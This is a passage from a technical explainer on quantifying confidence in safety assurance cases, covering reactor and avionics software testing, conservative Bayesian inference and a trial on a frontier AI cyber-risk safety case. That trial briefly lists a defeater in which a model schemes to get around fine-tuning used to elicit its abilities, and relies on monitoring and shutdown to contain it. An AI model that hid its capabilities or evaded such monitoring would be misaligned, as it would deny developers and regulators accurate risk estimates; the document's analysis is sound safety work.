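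Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. Bayesian reasoning suggests that this depends on whether the assessor's original figure allowed for problems she hadn't yet thought of. If it did, she should end up more confident, because one way the case could have failed has been ruled out. If it didn't, she was too confident to begin with.

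### What practitioners do

Most practitioners seem to rely on challenge and review. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, by Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber, draws on structured interviews with 19 people who work with assurance cases.

| Method or opinion | Practitioners, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Used review to gain confidence | 19 |
| Used defeaters | 12 |
| Used checklists | 9 |
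| Had used a quantitative method on a real system | 2 |
| Had a negative view of quantitative methods | 13 |
| Had a positive view of them | 1 |

The other five had no clear opinion of quantitative methods. The critics doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number, or that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities for them.

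The percentages are rough because the sample is so small. Two out of 19 is 11%, but even if the 19 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to a third. The dislike of numbers is much clearer, but it doesn't show that review gives better answers. A reviewer who declares a case convincing relies on the same kind of judgement as one who says "95%", and "convincing" is harder to check afterwards.

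Bloomfield and Rushby use two historical examples to warn that both verbal and numerical estimates can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about how the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that took too little account of unknowns.

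### Strength of knowledge

Assessors can guard against the Challenger mistake by reporting how well founded a probability is as well as the probability itself. Terje Aven, a risk researcher, proposed this for risk assessments under the name "strength of knowledge". If two assessors both give a claim 90%, one based on years of relevant data and the other on a hunch, the first would report strong knowledge and the second weak knowledge.

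In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to assurance cases but drop the probability. They mark each claim at the bottom of the argument as true, false or uncertain. An assessor can mark a claim true or false on the evidence only after finding that the evidence meets all four of their criteria.

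| Criterion | What an assessor might ask about the reactor's test log |
|---|---|
| Direction | Do enough representative tests point the same way, and did anyone look for evidence against the claim? |
| Interpretation | Would other competent people draw the same conclusion from the log? |
| Source | Are the testers free of conflicts of interest? If not, did someone independent verify the results? |
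| Method | Did the testers correctly apply a recognised method? If the method was new, did independent experts approve it? |

If the evidence falls short, the assessor may still assume the claim, as long as somebody can enforce it or would notice if it stopped being true. Otherwise she marks it uncertain.

The marks then pass up the argument. When a step has a sideclaim, the parent claim takes its mark from the subclaims if the sideclaim is true and is otherwise marked uncertain, so a failed sideclaim does not count as evidence against the parent. Hafver and colleagues mention a numerical version that gives the parent a 50% probability if the sideclaim is false, but they advise against it because it would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports.

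Their example is a program that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The top claim is that it finds cracks as well as an expert inspecting the structure up close. They suppose there is strong evidence that the program matches experts who look at the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs, and nobody has settled that doubt, so the top claim is uncertain. The developers can see from this result exactly what to study next, which they could not see from a figure of 80%.

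The method treats a claim that barely meets the criteria the same as one that easily exceeds them, so small doubts don't add up, however many items the argument needs. The criteria also require judgement, for example about whom to trust. A regulator who wants to calculate expected risk still needs a probability, so Aven's original proposal, which gives both pieces of information side by side, seems more useful to her. Hafver and colleagues say they have not yet tested their method on real cases.

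### A trial on a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried to work out how confident to be in an assurance case about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They started from a published template whose top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The template makes an inability argument, which says the system is safe because it lacks the ability to do the harm. Its two subclaims are that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

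The subclaim about novel attacks is hard to support because nobody can test for an attack they haven't imagined, so the template relies on monitoring instead. In Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical example, developers detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days, and the claim that the damage in that time would stay below $1 billion is based on past attacks.

The team lacked the time and access to consult human experts, so they ran a Delphi study with copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They created 50 "experts" with 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. Each gave a probability, saw a summary of all the answers and then answered again. The study stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was a weighted average that favoured experts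 whose answers had changed least between rounds. This is an odd choice for a Delphi study because it gives more weight to experts that ignore what they learn from the others.

Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters and got a better calibration score. They point out that the humans had an advantage, because their forecasts could have been made more than six months after the model's training data ended.

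This is encouraging, but a hundred questions is a small sample for comparing calibration. Sorted into ten bands of probability, that is only ten questions per band on average. Calibration also gives a forecaster no extra credit for being confident and right, as the daily forecast of 30% showed. The panel's answers tended to vary more on questions it got wrong, so its disagreement might have been a useful warning sign, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

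The team then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the worries that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, that developers have reasons not to shut a system down, and that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, the extra training that developers use to bring out its abilities. If these figures were right, the chance that none of the eight defeaters holds would be at most 27%, however they depend on one another. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of them before finishing a real case.

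When they ran the whole process ten times, the answers varied by only four to seven percentage points. They count this as a benefit because it makes the numbers easier to reproduce, but copies of one model would agree just as well if the model were consistently wrong. Nobody can later score the panel's 71% for "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" either, because that claim, unlike the Metaculus questions, has no definite answer by a definite date. Success on the forecasting questions is therefore only weak evidence that the panel can judge defeaters.

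To illustrate the confidence calculation, Barrett and colleagues assumed the probabilities for the claim that developers will take the AI offline within seven days. They did not use the panel for this claim.

| Stage | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the new attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
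| Take the AI offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The doubts left in the last column add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives zero confidence that all three stages will succeed. Multiplying the three confidences gives 21.8%. Barrett and colleagues also included 80% confidence in a sideclaim that the stages follow one another without delay, which reduced the product to 17%.

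They considered the product approximate, because the same people and budget might affect all three stages. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that it is exact here, because each figure is already conditional on the earlier stages, as the rule for a conditional chain requires. The revision figure applies once somebody has detected an attack, and the removal figure applies once the safety claim has become false.

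That answers the objection about dependence, if the assessor judges each stage assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. Even then, 21.8% is the probability of meeting all three deadlines, which is stricter than the claim. If developers take two days to detect an attack and two to revise the safety case, they can still take the AI offline within the week. The product is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of the seven-day claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also call the three inputs estimates, but the inputs were made up for the example, so the result is not evidence of how quickly a real company would act.

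The calculation is more informative when run backwards. To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, the assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven items behind it, whether she multiplies the confidences or adds up the doubts. These items are only part of the case, and a full case would require even higher confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for questions like whether executives would switch off a profitable product. Finding separate lines of support for the same claim would help, as would stating a probability in the claim itself and arguing for that directly.

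**Choosing which doubts to investigate.** The fragment has two defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument: attackers have sometimes gone undetected for many weeks, and managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. Under the assumed figures, refuting the doubt about detection would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, and refuting the doubt about managers would raise it to 20%. Refuting both would raise it to only 28%.

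Barrett and colleagues rank defeaters by adding the probability that the defeater is correct to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then dividing by the effort of investigating it. The defeater about detection scores 1.38 and the one about the shutdown procedure scores 0.85. With equal weights, the gain in confidence hardly affects these scores, because the gains are 0.08 and 0.03, while the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65. They recommend checking how much the ranking depends on the weights. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument come first, whatever their score.

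Some doubts can't be handled this way. For example, monitoring might miss a novel attack. Developers have to assess the risk of accepting that doubt, but they can't say how likely or harmful an unknown kind of attack would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the argument depends less on predicting the attack.

Despite the low figures, Barrett and colleagues think developers should assess confidence with methods like Assurance 2.0 as AI becomes more capable, because the process improves the safety case even if the final number is unreliable. They want people outside the company to search for defeaters, and they expect human experts to supply the probabilities for now, perhaps with help from language models. They think the most realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and the work done to reduce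 them.

They propose a diagram for executives that shows the quality of the evidence and the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the numerical confidence. In their example the numerical confidence is low, and they think an executive would be right to ask why. They would also state the chance of harm instead of the chance of safety, since people may take more risks when they hear "90% safe" than "10% unsafe".

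AI developers have no standard format for reporting any of this. As of 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases, and no equivalent of the aviation and car standards that require more assurance work for greater risks. Developers therefore had to decide how much assurance was enough. Barrett and colleagues recommend writing such guidelines, which regulators could require developers to follow. They also want safety cases to define "unacceptable risk" in numbers, for instance as more than a given chance of losing more than a given amount of money or number of lives.

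## Why can testing alone not supply the confidence?

Testing cannot always replace this judgement, because some systems would take too long to test. Engineers run the system many times, count the failures and calculate how reliable it is. This can work well for a reactor protection system, which rarely has to act, but it would take more than a hundred thousand years for an aircraft's flight controls.

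### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a protection system has a pfd of p, and the result of one test has no effect on the next. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An engineer who wants 99% confidence that the pfd is below p asks how long the run must be before a system with a pfd of p would have only a 1% chance of completing it:

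(1 − p)^n = 0.01, so n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Claiming a pfd of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes 4,603 tests without a failure, and claiming 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes only 50% more tests, whereas improving the claimed pfd tenfold takes ten times as many.

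The 99% here means only that a system with a pfd of p or worse has at most a 1% chance of passing. To get a degree of belief that the pfd is below p, the engineer also needs a prior. If she treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n clean tests her probability that the pfd is below p is 1 − (1 − p)^(n+1). Littlewood and Wright (1997) calculated in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that, for a p of 1 in 1,000, this probability reaches 99% after 4,602 tests, one fewer than the calculation without a prior requires.

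For systems that work continuously, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did the same with a failure rate of λ per hour. A system with that rate survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀). If all rates are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives each rate a density of t₀e^(−λt₀) after t₀ hours without a failure. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all the rates gives

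P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for n hours without a failure has a 50% chance of surviving another n hours. It has a 99% chance of surviving only another n/99 hours, which is about ten hours after a 1,000-hour test without a failure.

### What the tests must be like

These formulas assume that engineers select tests with the same probabilities that demands have in real use. Littlewood and Wright took up the problem because a reactor's owner had offered to run 5,000 simulated demands on its protection system. To generate each demand, the engineers first picked a type, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, according to its probability in operation. They then picked details such as the size and location of the break.

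Test results can mislead if the mix of demands in the tests differs from the mix in real use. Suppose 1% of real demands are slow leaks and the system fails on all of them but on no others, so its pfd is 1 in 100. It would have a 1% chance of passing 459 tests that matched real use, but a 63% chance if slow leaks turned up in the tests a tenth as often.

The runs must also be independent. Littlewood and Wright thought this reasonable for a reactor, where demands are far apart and the system restarts after each shutdown. It is much less reasonable for flight controls, which read nearly the same values many times a second. (Statisticians have ways of dealing with dependent tests, at a price.)

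Finally, the oracle must detect failures. If it misses nine out of ten, the engineer needs ten times as many tests. If the oracle and the software are based on the same misunderstanding, no number of tests will reveal the resulting failures.

The uniform prior also looks strange once the assessor doubts the oracle. Under that prior, the probability of 4,602 clean tests in a row is 1 in 4,603. An assessor who also thinks there is a 1% chance that the oracle approves everything should therefore be 98% sure, after such a run, that the oracle is broken. Hardly anyone would react this way, because hardly anyone starts out believing that a protection system has an even chance of failing on more than half its demands. Assessors bring other knowledge to the tests, even when they leave it out of the formula.

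### After a failure and a repair

If the system fails a test, the engineers have to find and remove the fault, since no regulator wants to license a reactor with a known fault in its protection system. One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and give it the same test again. This is less strict than it sounds, because it ignores the failure as well as the successes before it. A system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing the test of 4,603 demands, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually pass without any improvement.

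Littlewood and Wright instead keep all the evidence and calculate how many demands the system needs in total, given the number of failures so far.

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

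Under the rule in the middle column, a system that fails on its 1,000th demand must complete another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the original test required. But a system that fails on its 4,602nd demand needs only 2,033 more, so the failure makes its next test easier than the original.

Littlewood and Wright prefer the rule in the right-hand column, under which the next test is always harder. After a failure on the 4,602nd demand, for instance, the system must complete 4,627 more. With no failures, the chance of surviving the next 46 demands is roughly n / (n + 46), where n is the total so far. One failure roughly squares that fraction, so n has to double to bring the chance back to 99%. Unlike a 99% bound on the pfd alone, this rule also addresses how the system will perform in service, which is what the regulator cares about.

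Both rules assume that the repair changed nothing. If the repair succeeded, this assumption is pessimistic, which is sensible because the fault might have contributed very little to the pfd. But the repair could also have introduced a new fault much worse than the old one, in which case the assumption is optimistic. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge this second possibility but had no model for it.

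### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators set a much stricter limit than 1 in 1,000. A failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the combined life of all aircraft of that type. This usually means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

The figure comes from accident records. According to *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, a piece of European guidance, problems with an aircraft's systems accounted for about 10% of serious accidents. That led to a limit of one such accident in ten million hours for all the systems together. The guidance then assumes, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause one. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, dividing the limit among them allows each to occur once in a billion hours. Littlewood and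 Strigini point out that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in just one of their critical systems.

A system must run for a billion hours without failing before test evidence alone gives it even a 50% chance of surviving another billion. That is about 114,000 years, which Bloomfield and Rushby round up to 115,000. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours would take 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years.

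Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 1.14 million years. They then examined two ways people had hoped to avoid such long tests.

**Predicting from past repairs.** A reliability growth model uses the times between failures, recorded as engineers find and fix faults, to extrapolate the failure rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed six faults. At ten inputs a second, the flight target requires a failure rate below 3 in 10^15 inputs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the target once testers had removed 23 faults,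 but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to find. For the other five programs Butler and Finelli examined, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the remaining ones are both harder to find and less worth finding. In one command and control system, running the software nearly twelve times as long increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

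Separate teams can write three versions of a program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong together. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10^12 runs. Engineers could run enough tests to confirm the failure rate of each version. But they would also have to show that the versions fail independently, which requires showing that joint failures are extremely rare, and that takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

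In the best-known experiment on whether versions of a program fail independently, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that such experiments can refute independence for fairly unreliable programs but can never confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

An assessor with a favourable prior might hope to need less testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered a requirement for an even chance of running a million hours without failure, and a test of only 1,000 hours. In their example, an assessor who ends at 50% must already have been at 46% before the test. Almost all her confidence comes from somewhere else. (They used smooth priors, which leave out the possibility that the failure rate is exactly zero.)

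### Replies to the argument

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives an input only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the flight target in about 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because they were studying real-time control, but a reactor protection system is much closer to this exception than flight controls are. At ten minutes per simulated demand, one simulator could run 46,000 tests in about 320 days.

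Ashmore (2014) shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one important case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and developers who do only what the standards require may miss chances to reduce risk.

Littlewood and Strigini would largely agree. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that other authors credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a pfd of 1 in 10,000. They had set none, because what testers can show depends on the system and the resources available. Faster computers had also made very long simulated tests feasible. But as the tests get longer, doubts about the test equipment and the oracle become the main limit on confidence, and running more tests doesn't reduce those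 doubts.

A more basic objection is that nobody should apply probabilities to design faults. Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect think such figures waste resources and tempt people to fool themselves. They want better practices instead. Others accept the calculations and conclude that regulators are right to certify aircraft software without a demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini answer that these groups are disagreeing about which practices make accidents rare enough, which is already a question about probability. Their answer seems right, but it shows only that the practices need a link to failure rates and doesn't supply one.

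### Why following a standard does not fill the gap

The committee behind the DO-178 guidelines for aircraft software considered setting numerical limits on the probability of software errors. It concluded that no available method could give enough confidence in such figures, and set out good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini summed up the position unkindly: regulators demand a very low probability of failure, nobody can show that a system achieves it, and so regulators accept some other method that is not sufficient. (Some readers called this a caricature.)

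IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of failure probabilities. For a system that rarely has to act, level 3 means a pfd between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The standard also recommends stricter development practices at higher levels, but this does not imply that software developed with level 3 practices has a level 3 pfd.

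Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, find no scientific basis for that conclusion. The practices may well reduce the number of faults, but that number doesn't determine the pfd or the failure rate. A hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years produce about one failure every 50 years, while a single fault can cause one every day.

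In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the people who rely on IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following it shows about reliability. The industry had also not collected the necessary data, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

A company's track record gives only limited confidence in its next system. Suppose its method has produced n systems and all of them met their targets. If we know nothing else about the method, the probability that the next system will also succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and 98 are needed to reach 99%. Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the new system resembles the old ones and that somebody knows the old ones met their targets. The US National Academies also caution that an organisation with the best process can still produce seriously flawed software.

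Adding a good track record to a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone. But Littlewood and Strigini expect no dramatic improvement, and they doubt that combining evidence this way would bring the most demanding targets much closer.

### Aircraft that fly safely anyway

Yet regulators do certify airliners whose flight controls depend on software, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the aircraft's safety record justifies the decision. Extremely reliable software evidently exists. A large fleet can eventually fly enough hours to show this, but the regulator has to decide before the first passengers board.

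Luck is a poor explanation for a long series of good decisions, though it might explain one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance, treats engineering and operational judgement as the basis for showing that an aircraft complies with the rules, so the regulator relies on more than test results. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that, before statistical testing begins, assessors have good reason to believe that the software contains very few critical faults, and perhaps none, whereas the uniform prior assumes that they start from ignorance.

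## What can be concluded if the system may be perfect?

An assessor who thinks that software may have no critical faults can include this belief in her prior by giving a positive probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. The smooth priors in the last section gave that rate zero probability. This change allows useful predictions over periods far longer than any test.

### What counts as perfect

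In *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2009) call software perfect if it will never fail, however much it is used. If only faults cause failures, perfect software is the same as fault-free software.

Only critical failures count against perfection. Suppose the assurance case for a reactor protection system claims only that the system won't miss a shutdown. Its software can then be perfect even if it misspells words in its log or occasionally shuts the reactor down for no reason. Perfection also concerns only the design, so a perfect program can run on a computer whose power supply fails. Engineers calculate that risk separately.

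Software is correct if it does what its written specification requires, but the specification may be wrong. Rushby's *What Is S/W Assurance?* therefore defines perfection as correctness relative to the critical claims, which it takes directly from the assurance case. If the specification for the protection system omits slow coolant leaks, a program can follow it exactly and still miss a shutdown. Rushby's *Logic and Epistemology* (2013) describes a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 in which the software was correct but imperfect. Software can also be perfect but incorrect, if it departs from its specification only in ways that never affect safety.

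Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a subcontractor may want to show only that its software meets the specification in the contract, and would then count only departures from that specification as faults. The assessor of the whole plant can't use that claim unless she also has reason to believe the specification is correct.

Perfection also depends on the operating environment, and Zhao's *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* defines it for a specific one. The software that destroyed the first Ariane 5, for example, might have been perfect on Ariane 4.

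Nobody would notice the difference between a perfect system and one with a pfd of one in a trillion during the life of a reactor, but the reasons for believing in each are different. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) imagine an expert who says that a system is so simple, and so thoroughly verified, that its makers may have got it completely right. Another expert says that a system is too complex to be correct but that its pfd is surely tiny. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would be more comfortable making the first statement. The first does seem easier to defend, because the second expert has to know both that the system has faults and that those faults almost never cause a failure.

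A probability of perfection expresses someone's belief, but Littlewood and Rushby also picture it as a frequency. The probability of non-perfection (pnp) is then the proportion of programs with at least one critical fault, among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same problem using comparable methods. It will be larger for harder problems and sloppier methods.

### Why good practice points to perfection

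Developers use reviews, proofs and careful coding to try to leave no faults, and with a simple enough product they sometimes succeed. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that evidence of such practices therefore supports a claim of no faults more directly than it supports a failure rate. To estimate the probability of perfection, an assessor has to judge how often such work leaves no faults, but not how often any remaining faults would cause failures. This is still hard to judge, and the grounds for the judgement need separate treatment.

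A pfd also changes with the mix of demands. If the software has no faults, the mix doesn't matter, so the claim that it has none remains true at any plant with the same range of demands and the same required responses. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that this would help suppliers of car components who don't yet know which car a component will go into.

Verification aims at correctness, while the people responsible for a whole system want probabilities of failure. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) connects the two through the probability that the software is perfect.

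### A lower bound that does not shrink

Let P be the assessor's probability that the system is perfect. A perfect system survives any number of demands. A faulty one may or may not, so

probability of surviving n demands = P + (1 − P) × (probability that a faulty system survives n demands)

The last term can't be negative, so the probability of surviving is at least P. This lower bound doesn't depend on n, so it is the same for a thousand demands as for a billion.

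Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. Its pfd must be about 1 in 100,000 for it to have a 90% chance of surviving them all. Showing a pfd that low with 99% confidence would take about 460,000 tests without a failure, by the formula in the last section. A P of 0.9 gives the same chance of survival.

The advantage grows with the length of the period. Rushby noted in 2015 that Airbus A320 series aircraft had already made more than 62 million flights, and that a type might make a billion. A P of 0.9 would still be enough for a 90% chance of a billion flights without a critical software failure, whereas the probability of failure would otherwise have to be about 1 in 10 billion per flight.

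### What if the system is in the other 10%?

Few passengers would accept that argument as it stands. If P is 0.9 and a faulty system would fail on 1% of flights, the risk on the first flight is 1 in 1,000. If the system is faulty, a fleet making 40 flights a day has a 94% chance of a critical failure in its first week. Strigini and Povyakalo raise this objection themselves and agree that users and regulators would want some limit on the failure rate in case the software has faults.

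The worry is realistic. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong a costly assessment can be. Systems with very high failure rates have also passed verification. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022).

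Test flights would quickly reveal the extreme case, a system that fails on 1% of flights. Such a system has only a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 test flights without a failure. If the system being assessed completes them, the assessor's probability that it has such a fault falls, by Bayes' rule, from 10% to about 1 in 200,000. The risk of failure on the next flight is then about 1 in 20 million.

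A faulty system that would fail only once in 1,000 flights has a 37% chance of passing the same test, so passing is much weaker evidence that the system is not faulty. The assessor's probability that the system is faulty falls only to 3.9%, and the risk of failure on the next flight is about 1 in 25,000. That is about 800 times the risk that the more serious fault would pose after the test, even though the milder fault posed only a tenth of the risk beforehand.

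The conclusion therefore depends on what she believes about the pfd of a faulty system, and she probably has little basis for any such belief, since assessors rarely learn a system's true pfd. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only the beliefs she is willing to state. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer to the question asked.

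### Finding the worst prior

Suppose the assessor states only P, the system passes n demands, and she wants the probability R that it will survive the next m. Let q be the pfd that the system has if it is faulty. By Bayes' rule,

R = [P + (1 − P) × average of (1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P) × average of (1 − q)^n]

The denominator is the probability of passing the first n demands, and the numerator is the probability of passing all n + m. The averages are over her beliefs about q. Since she has stated no such beliefs, we look for the ones that make R as small as possible.

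Strigini and Povyakalo first prove that a single value of q is always at least as bad as any spread of values. For example, suppose a faulty system is equally likely to be of a good kind that passes the test 90% of the time or a bad kind that passes 10% of the time. On average, faulty systems pass 50% of the time. But 90% of those that pass are of the good kind, so a faulty system that has passed once has an 82% chance of passing the same test again. If every faulty system had a 50% chance of passing, the first test would be just as informative about whether the system was faulty, but a faulty system that passed would have only a 50% chance of passing again. The single value gives a worse prediction because no faulty system is better than another, so passing once doesn't make a faulty system more likely to pass again.

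The remaining step is to find the worst single value. The table lists several candidates, assuming that P is 0.5, the system has already passed 1,000 demands, and 1,000 are still to come.

| Pfd if the system is faulty | Chance that a faulty system passes the first 1,000 demands | Probability of perfection after it passes | Probability of surviving the next 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 99.996% | 99.996% |
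| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| 1 in 1,135 | 41.4% | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 52.5% | 95.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 50.3% | 99.5% |

If a faulty system fails often, the test would almost certainly have exposed it. If it fails very rarely, it probably passed the test, but it will probably get through the next 1,000 demands too. The danger is greatest in between, where failures are rare enough for the test to miss but common enough to cause trouble later.

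A little algebra gives the exact minimum. Write x for (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty system passes the first n demands. If the future is as long as the past, its chance of passing both is x², so

R = [P + (1 − P)x²] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives (1 − P)x² + 2Px − P = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is x = √P / (1 + √P), and putting it back into the formula gives

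worst-case R = 2√P / (1 + √P)

The worst case is 0.83 for a P of 0.5 and 0.97 for a P of 0.9. Before any tests, it was P, because a faulty system might have failed on the first demand.

Strigini and Povyakalo apply this to a safety-critical system in a new model of car. If the assessor gives the system only a 50% chance of being perfect and the fleet runs for a year without a failure, the chance of a second year without a failure is above 80%, provided the fleet stays the same size.

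### Short predictions and long ones

When the future and the past differ in length, x² becomes x^(1 + m/n). The worst case therefore depends only on P and on m/n, the ratio of future to past.

| Length of the future | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 | P = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the past | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Equal to the past | 82.8% | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| Ten times the past | 59.6% | 92.7% | 96.4% |
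| A hundred times the past | 51.6% | 90.5% | 95.3% |

In the top row, which suits a reactor protection system, testing provides most of the evidence. With the uniform prior in the last section, the system had to pass 4,602 tests for a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands. Even on the worst-case assumption about faulty systems, it needs only about 1,250 tests if P is 0.5 and about 160 if P is 0.9.

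The results in the bottom row are hardly better than P. If an assessor wants to predict far beyond the evidence from operation, nearly all her confidence must come from what she believed before the system ran.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that an assessor with 95% prior confidence who sees n hours without a failure can expect to see "another 10 × n" with no critical failures. They are right, because the worst-case probability is 96.4%, but she could have claimed 95% for those hours before the test. After the test she can also claim 95.3% for another 100 × n, so ten is not a special multiple. With 50% prior confidence, the same test gives a worst-case probability of only 60% of surviving ten times as long. With a uniform prior that leaves out perfection altogether, the probability is 9%.

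Rushby proposed a similar rule in 2015. He found that, for a P above 0.9, the chance of surviving a given number of flights is well above P once the system has completed a tenth of them. When P is exactly 0.9, the worst-case chance of surviving the remaining nine tenths is 92.9%. "Well above" is therefore a generous description, because in that case completing the first tenth removes less than a third of the doubt.

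The formula can also give the P needed for a chosen level of confidence, which may be more useful to someone planning a deployment. For a future as long as the past, 90% confidence requires a P of 0.67, 95% requires 0.82 and 99% requires 0.96. These values are demanding, but each is lower than the confidence it supports.

### How a pessimistic prior can mislead

An assessor who wants to be careful might choose the prior that seems most pessimistic to her. Suppose she gives perfection a probability of 0.5 and assumes that a faulty system is equally likely to have any pfd between 0 and 1. A faulty system then fails, on average, on half of all demands.

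After 1,000 demands without a failure, however, this prior gives a 99.95% chance of surviving the next 1,000. The worst case is 82.8%, so the pessimistic prior understates the risk by a factor of more than 300. Under that prior, a faulty system had only a 1 in 1,001 chance of passing the test, so she treats the pass almost as proof of perfection. If she assumed instead that a faulty system fails on every demand, a single success would make her certain that the system is perfect.

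A prior that is cautious before testing may not be cautious afterwards. Under a prior where faulty systems are expected to fail often, tests are also expected to expose them, so a system that passes looks more likely to be perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo don't object to a specific prior if the assessor has strong reasons for it, but they suggest comparing its result with the worst case to see how much of the predicted reliability depends on the choice of prior.

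### One worst case for each question

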